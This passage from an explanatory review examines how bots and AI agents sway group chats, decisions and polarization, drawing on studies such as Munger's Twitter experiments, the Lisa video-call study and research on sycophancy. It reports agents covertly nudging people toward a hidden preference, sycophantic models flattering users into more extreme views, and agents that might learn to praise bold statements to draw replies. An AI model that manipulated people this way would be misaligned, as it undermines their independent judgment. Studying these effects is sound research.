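One well-known experiment did find that bots changed what people wrote. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) looked for white men on Twitter who repeatedly used a racist slur to harass others. An account he controlled then sent each man an unprompted reply reproaching him. Munger varied whether the account appeared to belong to a white or a black man and whether it had many or few followers, then tracked the harassers for two months.

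The men used the slur less when the reproach came from the white account with many followers. The other accounts had little success, and one group used more racist language after a reproach from a black account with only two followers, according to VICE News' *Twitter bots can fight racism if they're white and popular*. Macmillan Learning's *A Twitter Experiment Provides IV and DV Practice for Your Students* notes that the popular white account had no effect on men who weren't anonymous. The extra slurs after the unpopular black account's message came from these men, who aimed most of them at the account.

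In a second experiment, *Don't @ Me* (2021), Munger replied to people in uncivil arguments about the 2016 election. Messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one.

These experiments are more relevant to group norms than the studies of votes, because they measured how people talked to each other. They don't show that anyone became less prejudiced. A labelled agent in a friends' chat would also lack the conditions that made the reproach work, since it can't pass for a popular man of the same race and the friends aren't anonymous. But if the agent asked Sam to stop needling Lena, he would have to respond in front of people whose opinion he cares about.

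Two studies of protest movements suggest that bots can affect how people feel and whom they interact with, even when their opinions don't change. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) compared 303 people who had replied to a bot during a discussion of climate protests with 184 similar people who hadn't. Over the next 30 days, those who had replied to a bot became more negative in tone than the others. They were about as likely to switch sides on the protests (7% compared with 6%). But these people chose to reply to a bot, and whatever led them to do so may also have made them more negative.

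The same team then studied the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026), tracing who retweeted whom at the peak in June and again in September. When a person's contacts had more links to bots in June, fewer of those contacts were still connected to each other in September. Closely connected communities showed the same pattern. The losses were concentrated among the movement's supporters.

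Li and colleagues suggest that bots add noise that makes talking to other people less rewarding. If so, a study that measured only opinions would miss this harm. But bots also gather around topics that are drawing crowds, and those crowds may be the quickest to break up even without bots. The software classed 55% of the core accounts as bots (42% at another threshold), so humans misidentified as bots could greatly affect the results.

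### How weak influence could spread

A bot that changes few people directly could still matter if those people change others. Suppose each person who changes leads r others to do the same, on average. One initial change then produces

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

changes in total, as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so spreading adds little. If r is 0.8, the total is 5.

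Oda and colleagues review research suggesting that a weak, unobtrusive bot can spread its messages further than a pushy one because it doesn't drive its followers away. This spread would also be hard to detect in surveys. Eady and colleagues compared people with more and less exposure, and if the more exposed had passed their new views on to the less exposed, the difference between the two groups would have shrunk.

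This argument needs a realistic value of r, and none of these studies measured one. Oda and colleagues looked for effects on other users in the votes and replies that award recipients later received, and found almost none. But the awards hadn't changed the recipients much either, so there was little effect to pass on to other users.

In a chat of six friends, an agent's influence can spread to only six people, though it can still be strong because everyone hears everyone else. The friends can also repeat the agent's ideas in other chats, where people may not know that the ideas came from an agent.

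### From strangers on Twitter to a chat among friends

The finding that most people hardly saw the Russian posts doesn't apply to group chats. Those posts made up less than 3% of all posts from Russian accounts, news media and politicians in the average respondent's feed. In the student teams that Nixon and colleagues followed, the AI teammate could take up to about 30% of the turns. An agent's messages in a family chat don't compete with 106 news posts a day, and every member is likely to see them, including those who haven't made up their minds.

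The decisions are different too. Ordinary election campaigns mostly fail to persuade people who have supported a party for years. But few people have a settled view about which restaurant to book or which roofing firm to hire, so one message at the right moment might be enough to sway them, particularly if it determines which options they consider.

Scripted accounts also couldn't follow a conversation. Oda's bot sent the same few sentences to everyone, while an unprompted agent can answer the objection Lena has just made and remember what persuaded her last month. Even the Zurich team's Reddit accounts, which wrote tailored arguments, usually posted only once in a thread.

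Bots may sway people less in groups whose members already know each other. Friends know each other's tastes and can check a claim by asking someone they trust. Colleagues who have seen an agent make a mistake may discount what it writes for months afterwards.

So the social bot record is a good reason to doubt that hidden accounts on open platforms have been swinging elections, but it is weak evidence about agents in private groups. It does support treating message and reply counts as poor measures of an agent's influence, whether a critic is alarmed by the number of posts or a vendor cites replies as proof that the agent helps.

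### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing test would study existing groups, such as friends, families and work teams, with every member's consent. Researchers would randomly assign each group an unprompted agent, a reactive agent or no agent, and follow the groups for several months. They could then compare how members talk, who gets answered and what the groups spend their time on.

To measure influence on decisions, the researchers could have the agent lean slightly towards one of two reasonable options, such as two restaurants at the same price, with a coin toss deciding which one each time. If the agent has no influence, groups will pick the option it favours half the time, whatever their tastes. About 780 decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, so 100 groups making eight decisions each would be enough. The researchers could also ask members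 privately what they prefer before and after each discussion, which would show whether the agent had changed their minds or they had just gone along.

This test avoids the ethical problem that stopped Bail and colleagues, because the choices are harmless and members know in advance that the agent may lean. That warning would probably make them more guarded than ordinary users, so the test could understate the agent's influence, and it couldn't cover hidden agents. But if hundreds of groups picked the agent's favourite no more than half the time, the sceptics would have much better evidence than anything from Twitter.

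## Does one AI member change what a small group decides?

Everyone in a chat of six friends sees what an agent posts, and the agent can post repeatedly, so even a small influence per message might add up. A simple averaging model shows how quickly that could happen, although several of its assumptions don't hold for real people.

### Small pulls that add up

Suppose the friends rate the idea of camping on the island from 0 to 10. Their average is 2, and the agent keeps arguing as if its own rating were 6. After each round of messages, every friend moves to a weighted average of the ratings in the chat, with weight w on the agent and the rest spread equally over the six friends. The friends' influence on each other then cancels out, and only the agent moves their average. Write xₜ for that average after t rounds and a for the agent's position:

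xₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)xₜ + wa, which gives xₜ = a − (a − x₀)(1 − w)ᵗ.

Each round closes a share w of the remaining gap. If w is 0.05, the average reaches 2.2 after one round, about 3.6 after ten and about 5.5 after forty. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a general version of this model in 1974.

In the long run the friends get to 6 however little weight they give the agent, unless they give it none at all. That is hard to believe. It depends on an agent that never moves, friends who forget where they started, and a weight that never changes. Relaxing any one of these makes a big difference:

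| Change to the model | Where the friends' average ends up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 |
| The agent also moves 5% of the way towards the friends each round | 4 |
| The agent moves 20% of the way towards the friends each round | 2.8 |
| Each friend keeps a weight of 15% on their original opinion | 3 |
| The weight on the agent halves after every round | 2.4 |

Short discussions limit the agent too. If the friends settle the question in three rounds, even the unmodified model gets them only to 2.6.

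A group's decision can shift by more or less than its members' average opinion. Suppose three people vote between two restaurants, and an agent raises each person's chance of voting for the agent's favourite by five percentage points. If each person started at 50%, the favourite's chance of winning rises from 50% to 57.5%, so majority voting magnifies the effect. If each started at 10%, its chance of winning rises only from about 3% to 6%. An agent with a weak influence on everyone would therefore affect the decision most when the group is evenly split.

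### Agents in a description game

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured a similar influence on a group's language. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing one tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each round, software paired the members at random. Each member wrote one English sentence about the shape, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned people more money, so the group had a reason to settle on a shared description, but nobody gave them one. People knew that some of their partners might be AI, but not how many.

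The researchers varied the share of agents and measured agreement as the average similarity among all the members' final sentences.

| Agents' share | People and agents | Agreement compared with the all-human group | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24 and 0 | – | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | +8.0% | Agents (not statistically significant) |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | −23.1% | People |
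| 50% | 12 and 12 | −14.5% | People |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | +4.3% | People |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree by picking up their wording. With more agents, neither side fully adopted the other's descriptions, and agreement fell. It recovered when agents made up three quarters of the group, but the group then settled on the agents' descriptions. The group with three agents had chosen words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the description they ended up using.

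The averaging model can't produce the fall in the middle, because in that model everyone always moves closer together. Real people sometimes hold out.

When agents were a third of the group, the average agent used the words that survived to the end roughly 1.5 times as often as the average person did, counting only the first three rounds after each word appeared. Chen and colleagues write that the agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, but this figure is adjusted for the number of people and agents, so 50% would mean that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. Without that adjustment, the eight agents would account for about 44% of the early uses, which is more than their third of the group but not a majority.

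Two further groups, also one-third agents, tested how much an agent's stubbornness matters. In one, the researchers told the agents to imitate their partners. Agreement didn't change significantly, but the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the words fell from 0.60 to 0.34. In the other, the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording. The ratio rose to 1.30, while agreement fell by a further 9.6%. So the stubborn agents shaped more of the ideas but didn't bring everyone to their position, contrary to the averaging model's prediction. The ratio can also rise because the agents' influence on the words falls, so it isn't a clean measure of how much influence they gained.

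A weaker AI model had less effect. When the researchers replaced the agents with a smaller Qwen model, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group's 0.695. The smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people converged less on its descriptions and more on each other's. Companies now put far more capable models than either of these into group chats, and those models can repeat a position consistently for weeks.

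People also copied their partners' wording less in the last 20 rounds of the game than in the first 20, and stuck more to their own sentences. If group chats work the same way, an agent that posts a restaurant poll at the start of a discussion will have more influence than one that posts it after the friends have been talking for a while.

In a questionnaire afterwards, people were also less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale after controlling for how similar the sentence was to their own and to the group's. This reluctance would mostly not affect hidden agents, because people can barely identify them. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead more willing to adopt sentences they thought an AI had written, but that group included only six people.

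A serious weakness of the experiment is that its 127 human participants were exactly enough to fill one group for each condition. The 23% drop therefore comes from comparing only two groups, which can differ for many reasons, such as an early description that happens to catch on in one of them. The significance tests can't rule out such differences as the cause, because members of the same group influence each other. The condition with the fewest agents also had only three, too few to establish that agents adapt to people when outnumbered.

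One agent among six friends makes up about 14% of a chat's members, which is closest to the share in the group with three agents. But the comparison could be misleading, because a person in that group would have met an agent in only about five of the 40 rounds, and each exchange was private. In a group chat, everyone reads everything the agent posts, so its share of the messages may matter more than its share of the members. People choosing a house also have money at stake and reasons for what they want, unlike people describing a shape.

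### At the table, on the edge or in a private room

The agents in the description game had no preferred outcome beyond matching their partners, but Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an agenda in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*. They recruited 18 pairs of people who already knew each other, such as friends and colleagues. Each pair held three video discussions with Lisa, a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pairs played consultants advising a school on signature pizzas, a course in global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers gave each person a starting preference. They also gave Lisa one without telling the participants, and Lisa subtly nudged the pair towards it.

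Every pair used three arrangements, one for each topic:

- **At the table.** Lisa appeared beside the two people at the same size. It could raise a virtual hand with an audible ping, or start speaking after three seconds of silence.
- **On the edge.** Lisa appeared smaller and further out. It could hear the discussion and raise its hand silently, but it could speak only after someone clicked a button to invite it in. Either person could send it out again.
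- **In a private room.** Lisa was absent from the shared call. Each person could leave to talk to it alone, and it couldn't hear the main discussion.

After raising its hand, Lisa could speak only if someone responded or the conversation paused. People usually did respond, because they treated Lisa much as they would a colleague, so their manners partly determined when it spoke. They finished their thought and then asked what it wanted to add. They turned to it during lulls, and some asked it for a sanity check after the pair had already agreed. Each invitation let Lisa argue for its preference again, and a follow-up question within five seconds let it continue.

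People knew that ignoring software doesn't hurt it, but they were polite to the agent partly because the other person was watching. One participant explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans." This is normative influence from the other person, and it makes people less likely to ignore the agent.

Having a partner also protected people in the pairs. When the person with the stronger opinion challenged Lisa, the other often began to question it too. When Lisa took one person's side, that person often softened their position or drew the other back in. One participant worried that their partner would feel crowded out by "me and this AI thing".

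The button in the edge arrangement did less than its designers might have hoped. Lisa's raised hand made people curious, and they invited it in earlier than they had planned. Most then left it there for the rest of the discussion, even when it frustrated them. Some kept it to avoid negotiating its removal with the other person. A colleague who dislikes an agent in a work channel might leave it on for the same reason.

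People could leave the private room when they disagreed with Lisa, so there were few arguments. They usually arrived with a narrow question, and Lisa praised their idea before adding its own angle. In the discussion of the global citizenship course, Lisa had a hidden preference for a course that taught students to see humanity as one interconnected system. One person asked Lisa about holding a Japanese tea ceremony and came back talking about trade routes. Their partner took up the theme, and the discussion moved from cultural experiences towards trade.

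The partner in that pair heard that Lisa had suggested trade, but not how the conversation had moved there from tea. The person who had been in the room heard a suggestion that seemed to support their own idea. Neither had much reason to be suspicious. Privacy also made some pairs more combative. In one, each person separately asked Lisa for help defeating the other's argument. Participants with strong assigned preferences said they watched less for errors in the private room than when Lisa was on the edge.

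Moving an agent from a group chat to private conversations may make its influence harder to notice. This matters for personal assistants such as OpenAI's dots, which speak only to their owners. If four colleagues each consult an assistant before a meeting, each may bring a version of its advice, and nobody can challenge the AI because it isn't in the meeting.

Johnson and colleagues didn't include discussions without Lisa, so their experiment can't show whether Lisa changed any pair's decision. Participants rated Lisa's influence on the outcome from 0 to 100, and the ratings didn't differ significantly among the arrangements. But people can't report influence they didn't notice. The evidence that Lisa's influence went unnoticed comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations, which is persuasive for the tea ceremony but harder to generalise. The arrangements also varied both how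 visible Lisa was and how much people could control it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### How an AI changes the way people treat each other

An agent can alter a discussion even if nobody adopts its position. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. The agent wrote messages about three times as long as the students', repeated itself more and used more language associated with leadership. It suggested ways to organise the ranking and kept asking the students whether they agreed. They often answered with short messages of approval.

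Once students recognised the AI, they began to treat it as a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again or remind them which items were left. Even in this seemingly subordinate role, an AI can drop an item from the list or describe a tentative idea as settled. The students also asked the AI to confirm their judgments, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the students did less of the reasoning themselves.

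The agent talked like a leader, but that doesn't mean it had influence. Its messages were not significantly more likely than the students' to draw responses. In their five-week study of student teams that worked with the agent, Alex Ivy, Nixon and colleagues also found that students used fewer words of agreement when replying to it than when replying to each other. This may be partly because Alex mostly asked questions or invited people to speak, and neither usually calls for agreement.

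*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), by several of the same researchers, looked at how people in such teams felt. According to Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the study compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes. Students who worked with the AI responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the team. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.

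Graffius, a management consultant, points out that the teams with an AI had one person fewer. Each student in those teams had only one other person who might respond to a message, instead of two. Some of the lost sense of belonging could come from the missing person rather than the AI. A third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would have helped separate these explanations. The agent also ran on a small, cheap model with a fixed personality, and it talked a lot while adding little new information.

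Earlier work suggests that an artificial member can also make people talk to each other more. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people played 30 rounds of a collaborative game with a small robot. Depending on the group, the robot ended each round by making a vulnerable remark (such as admitting a mistake), making a neutral remark, or saying nothing. People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked to each other substantially more than people in the other groups. They also shared the conversation somewhat more equally and thought better of their group.

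The robot's remarks were brief and came at fixed moments, which left people plenty of room to talk, while the AI in the mountain rescue teams filled the chat. The difference in results may therefore have as much to do with how much an agent says as with what it says. An agent can also affect a group's norms without proposing any. If the agent admits that it got the ferry time wrong, Sam may find it easier to admit that he got the bill wrong.

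It is less clear whether these changes affect what groups decide. Nixon and colleagues write that single-session studies have shown an AI teammate can change a group's moral decisions, citing the survival and mountain rescue studies. But the survival task wasn't a moral dilemma, and Choi and colleagues didn't compare the teams' final rankings. In his account of the rescue study, Graffius describes changes in how people talked and felt, not in which option they chose, and he criticises the study for lacking strong measures of decision quality.

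### Conforming to an AI's moral judgment

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on moral choices, from people who answered one at a time. The study adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers before the real participant spoke. Researchers at the Russian bank Sberbank gave 165 people 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, participants first heard an answer that most people in their culture would reject.

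Some participants heard it from six actors on a video call, who all gave the same answer. Others heard it from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, though a research assistant was playing recordings. The voice gave some of these participants only its answer, and added a sentence or two of moral reasoning for the rest.

People conformed more to the AI when it gave reasons. The researchers describe the reasoning AI's effect as comparable to that of the six actors. If so, one AI that gives reasons can influence people about as much as a unanimous group can, even on questions that many people would say a machine shouldn't decide.

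This comparison doesn't show whether the AI was persuasive because it was an AI or because it gave reasons, since the script gave the actors answers but no arguments. A single human offering the same reasons might have done just as well. The paper also describes its main measure confusingly. The measure is people's distance from a set of "predicted" answers, and a small distance counts as conformity. But the paper says these answers came from a control group that heard nobody else's opinion, so being close to them would normally indicate independence. The conclusion holds only if the predicted answers were the ones in the script.

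Venerina and colleagues also didn't let people discuss the dilemmas. In Asch's experiments, people conformed much less when even one other person broke with the majority. Johnson's pairs behaved similarly when one partner's doubts about Lisa encouraged the other's. An agent might therefore sway people more easily one at a time than in a group where someone is willing to object.

### What would show an effect on decisions

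The strongest evidence is that an AI member can change how a discussion unfolds. It can take over the organising, draw polite attention and make people respond to each other more or less, depending on how it behaves. Effects on wording are plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of groups, most of which had at least eight agents. For final decisions, the clearest result comes from the hiring experiment described earlier, in which groups with a facilitator chose the right candidate more often, but that facilitator did not favour any candidate. None of these studies shows that one agent arguing for an option makes a group more likely to choose it.

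The coin-toss test proposed for existing groups, in which chance decides which of two reasonable options the agent favours, would detect such an effect. It wouldn't show whether there is anything special about an AI, because any member who argues for a restaurant has some influence on where the group eats. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the agent with a person. They could ask groups of three to choose which of two charities receives a real $50 donation, and assign each group to one of four conditions:

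- no fourth member
- an agent that takes part but has no favourite
- an agent that argues for a charity picked by coin toss
- a person who argues for a charity picked by coin toss, with the same arguments and the same number of messages

All the groups would contain three people free to make up their own minds, which avoids the problem with the mountain rescue study. The condition with a neutral agent would show how much of any change comes simply from having an AI in the group. If an agent raised each member's chance of voting for its charity from 50% to 55%, about 350 decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting the resulting shift in outcomes. Distinguishing that agent's effect from that of a person with no influence would take about 700 decisions in each of the two conditions.

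Researchers could estimate w, the weight people give the agent, by asking for members' private views before and after the discussion, as in the coin-toss test. Suppose members rate one charity from 0 to 10, and the agent argues for a rating of 8 in half the groups and 2 in the other half. If the groups end up at 5.3 and 4.7 on average, the difference between them is 10% of the difference between the ratings the agent argued for (0.6 out of 6). Over ten messages, that corresponds to a w of about 0.01, a fifth of the value in the camping example. Researchers could then check whether w shrinks as the agent repeats itself.

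The researchers could use existing software to repeat the test with the agent in private rooms. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform that runs live sessions with any number of people and AI agents, and can switch an agent on only at certain stages of a task. If the agent's charity won as often in private rooms as in the open chat, while members reported less influence, that would confirm what the conversation about the tea ceremony only suggests.

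## Would an unprompted agent make groups more extreme?

Even an agent with no preference of its own could strengthen group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leans. This differs from the usual sense of polarization, in which two camps move apart. Group polarization often occurs without AI, and psychologists have studied it for more than 60 years.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI speaking in a like-minded group chat makes the group more or less extreme. Any answer has to combine experiments on people talking to each other with experiments on people talking one-on-one with an AI, and the two sets of results suggest different conclusions.

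### When people who agree talk to each other

James Stoner, a student at MIT, came across the effect in his 1961 master's thesis. Sunstein (1999) recounts in *The Law of Group Polarization* that Stoner gave male graduate students of management 12 dilemmas about risk. In one, someone with a secure job for life gets an offer from a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of success at which the person should accept the offer. The students then discussed the dilemmas in groups until they all agreed, and afterwards wrote down their private opinions again.

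Twelve of the 13 groups chose more risk than their members had chosen beforehand, although most people at the time expected committees to compromise and play safe. Private opinions moved less, with 39% becoming riskier, 16% becoming more cautious and 45% staying the same.

Researchers first called this the "risky shift", but some dilemmas reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. The direction of the shift depended on where the group started, and groups that started further from the middle moved further. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in French students' attitudes to Charles de Gaulle and to Americans, which involved no risk, and named it group polarization. In a 1976 review, David Myers and Helmut Lamm stated the general rule that a group's average view tends to become more extreme after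 discussion, in the direction it already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this a law, but adds that it is a statistical regularity and that some groups end up in the middle.

Sunstein later helped test it on politics. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie asked 63 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action with others from their own city. Groups in Boulder, which is mostly liberal, became more liberal on all three issues, while those in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

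The effect also shows up in text chats between strangers. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 391 groups of three Americans discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. In 88 of these groups, no two members started on opposite sides. The researchers scored how far each person's view was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. During the discussion, the average score rose from 2.08 to 2.39 in the one-sided groups. In the groups with members on both sides, it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be due to chance.

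Li and colleagues ran this comparison after the fact and didn't assign people to one-sided groups at random. Those groups formed because too few people on one side had signed up, and roughly three quarters of them discussed the same topic, federal funding for public broadcasting. Still, the discussion itself is the likely cause. Among people in one-sided groups who watched an unrelated video before the chat, scores rose by only about 0.02 during the video and then by 0.36 during the chat.

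### Why discussion has this effect

One explanation, called informational influence, is that people share arguments. Members of a group that leans towards a plan mostly know arguments in its favour, and each knows some that the others haven't thought of. When they talk, everyone hears new reasons to believe what they already believed.

Comparison with others is the main rival explanation. Many people like to think of themselves as, for example, a little more adventurous than average. When they find out that the others are just as adventurous, they have to take a more adventurous position to stay above average. This is closer to normative influence and doesn't require any arguments. Sunstein cites a 1967 experiment in which people who learned each other's positions without discussing them still shifted about half as much as people who had a discussion. He points out that the positions could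 also have served as evidence, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

A third account, based on group identity, is that people move towards what they think is typical of their group, and a rival group can make the typical view seem more extreme. In a 1990 experiment by Hogg, Turner and Davidson, groups became more cautious when they faced a risk-taking rival and took more risks when they faced a cautious one.

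Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that arguments and comparison work together, and that arguments usually have the larger effect. An unprompted agent could affect all of these. It can supply arguments, post a poll with a running vote count that shows everyone where the others stand before anyone has given a reason, and remind a team what the rival department thinks. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), people who saw AI accounts argue in polarized terms reacted more emotionally and felt a stronger sense of belonging to their own side. But applying the older explanations to agents is inference, because Stoner and the others studied all-human groups.

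### Counting arguments

Suppose four of the friends planning the island weekend are thinking of hiring a sailing boat. Each knows two arguments for it and one against, and all 12 arguments are different and equally good.

| What a friend has heard | For | Against | Balance | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own arguments | 2 | 1 | +1 | 67% |
| Everyone's arguments | 8 | 4 | +4 | 67% |
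| Everyone's, plus three from an agent in favour | 11 | 4 | +7 | 73% |
| Everyone's, plus three from an agent against | 8 | 7 | +1 | 53% |

If a friend's enthusiasm follows the balance of arguments, talking alone raises it from +1 to +4. An agent that adds three arguments in favour raises it to +7, and one that adds three against returns it to +1, where each friend started.

A group that becomes more extreme in this way isn't necessarily making a mistake. If the 12 arguments are independent and sound, a careful person who knew all of them would be keener on the boat than someone who knew three. Becoming keener in order to look adventurous in front of Lena is harder to defend, but an observer couldn't tell the two apart.

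If enthusiasm follows the share of arguments in favour, talking doesn't change it, because the share stays at 67%. Some other process would then have to make the group more extreme. For example, the friends may keep their objections to themselves once they see which way the chat is going. Each would then know eight arguments for the boat and only their own objection, which gives a balance of +7 and a share of 89%. On the balance measure, their silence has the same effect as an agent adding three arguments in favour.

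The outcome also depends on which arguments the friends all know. If all four know the same two arguments for the boat, but each has a different objection, sharing everything gives the group two arguments for it and four against. The group should then change its mind, as in the hidden profile experiments. An agent that draws out quiet members can therefore make a group more extreme or reverse its view, depending on what those members know.

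Some arguments are also easier to make than others. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries and found that juries tended to award more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favoured arguments for higher awards. An agent that neutrally asked such a jury for more arguments might push the award up.

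### Three things an agent might do

An agent that supports the majority with new arguments produces the +7 in the table. Repeating an argument adds nothing to the count, although it can make the argument seem weightier. Earlier research suggests that established groups polarize less than new ones, perhaps because their members have already heard each other's arguments. If that is why, an agent that keeps supplying new arguments could make established groups polarize as much as new ones.

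An agent that supplies missing arguments would tend to make groups less extreme, even if it ignored which side the group favoured. Suppose some friends are deciding whether to hire a boat, and the agent has a list of 12 arguments for and 12 against. The friends have raised eight for and four against, so four for and eight against are missing. If the agent picks three of the missing arguments at random, it will add one for and two against on average, reducing the lead of the arguments for hiring from four to three. This effect is small, and it depends on who wrote the list. A boat-hire company's list might have 20 arguments for and eight against. Twelve of the 16 missing arguments would then be in favour, and picking three at random would increase the lead to 5.5 on average.

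Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot much like this. They surveyed 66 experts to compile a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare, then ran ten-minute chats with more than 4,000 people in groups of four or five. Two, five and eight minutes into a chat, the bot picked an argument nobody had mentioned and posted it with the words "Have you considered". In the first experiment, people in groups with the bot raised 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. There was also a gain in the second experiment, and labelling the bot as an AI made no significant difference.

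In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt that members had less opportunity to take part, and in three of its four versions they thought the discussion represented people's views less well. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the arguments sometimes interrupted the discussion. They also note that the list contained mainstream ideas and no fringe ones. Their main results are about the arguments people raised, so they don't show whether anyone's opinion became more or less extreme.

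An agent could also reward strong statements. When Tom writes that anyone who'd rather take the ferry is boring, the agent replies "Love the spirit!" The reply adds no argument, but it shows everyone what gets praised, and the friend who gets seasick may decide not to mention it. An agent tuned to get replies could learn to do this, since bold statements tend to start conversations. Of the three behaviours, this one has the least evidence. It would work by leading people to compare themselves with whoever was praised and to keep quiet if they disagree. Researchers have studied both effects among people, but apparently not with an AI giving the praise.

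### Agreeable by default

Echoing seems the most likely of the three for an agent with no special instructions, because language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. After just one conversation with a sycophantic model about a real quarrel, people were less willing to take responsibility and make up. If Sam and Lena each asked a private assistant about last year's bill, both might return to the chat more certain of being right.

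In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested this on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. The increase came mainly from one-sided facts, which fits the argument-sharing explanation. Flattery mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

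*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see. It shows that true examples can mislead even a perfectly rational person if an AI picks them to fit that person's guess.

The best evidence against this worry is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a range of tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who talked to the AI than among those who didn't.

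When the researchers told the AI to be more sycophantic, the gap still shrank, but by less. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in Rathje's experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and that only models instructed to be more agreeable or more disagreeable sometimes did. So ordinary sycophancy may be too weak to make people more extreme, while stronger sycophancy can do so on political subjects.

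The sailing boat example shows how a sycophantic AI might make people's views less extreme. Suppose a friend who knows two arguments for the boat and one against asks an AI, which adds five for and three against, roughly the slant Conlon and Schwardmann measured. The friend's balance rises from +1 to +3, but the share in favour falls from 67% to 64%, because the AI's arguments are less slanted than the ones the friend already knew. If people respond to the share, or pay more attention to objections they hadn't thought of, the AI makes them less keen. An agent could have the same effect in a group that agrees about nearly everything.

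But in all these experiments each person talked to the AI alone. When members of a group disagree, the agent can't agree with everyone at once, and siding with the majority would leave the minority more isolated. Everyone also sees whom the agent approves of, and comparing themselves with each other adds pressure that doesn't exist in a private chat. On the other hand, members can see the agent agree with one person and later with someone who holds the opposite view, and they might stop taking its approval seriously. Sycophancy could therefore have a larger or smaller effect in a group than in private.

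### When opposing views help and when they backfire

If one-sided arguments make groups more extreme, balanced ones should help, and deliberative polls give some support to this. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s and 1990s. Organizers invite a random sample of citizens, give them briefing materials with arguments from several sides, and have them talk in small groups with trained moderators. Participants answer a private questionnaire before and after. Sunstein reports that these groups don't systematically polarize. He attributes this to the briefing materials, because in the classic experiments all the arguments came from the participants.

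The materials may not be the only reason deliberative polls avoid polarization. Their random samples also produce mixed groups, and Li's mixed groups didn't polarize even without a moderator. Li's one-sided groups became more extreme even though all participants had read a short neutral briefing on the policy. That briefing gave basic facts and was much less thorough than the materials for a deliberative poll. Even so, a neutral summary posted by an agent at the start of a chat among people who agree probably can't be relied on to keep them moderate.

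Exposure to opposing views can also make people more extreme. In a 2018 experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow a bot for a month. Each day it reposted 24 messages from politicians and other prominent people on the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

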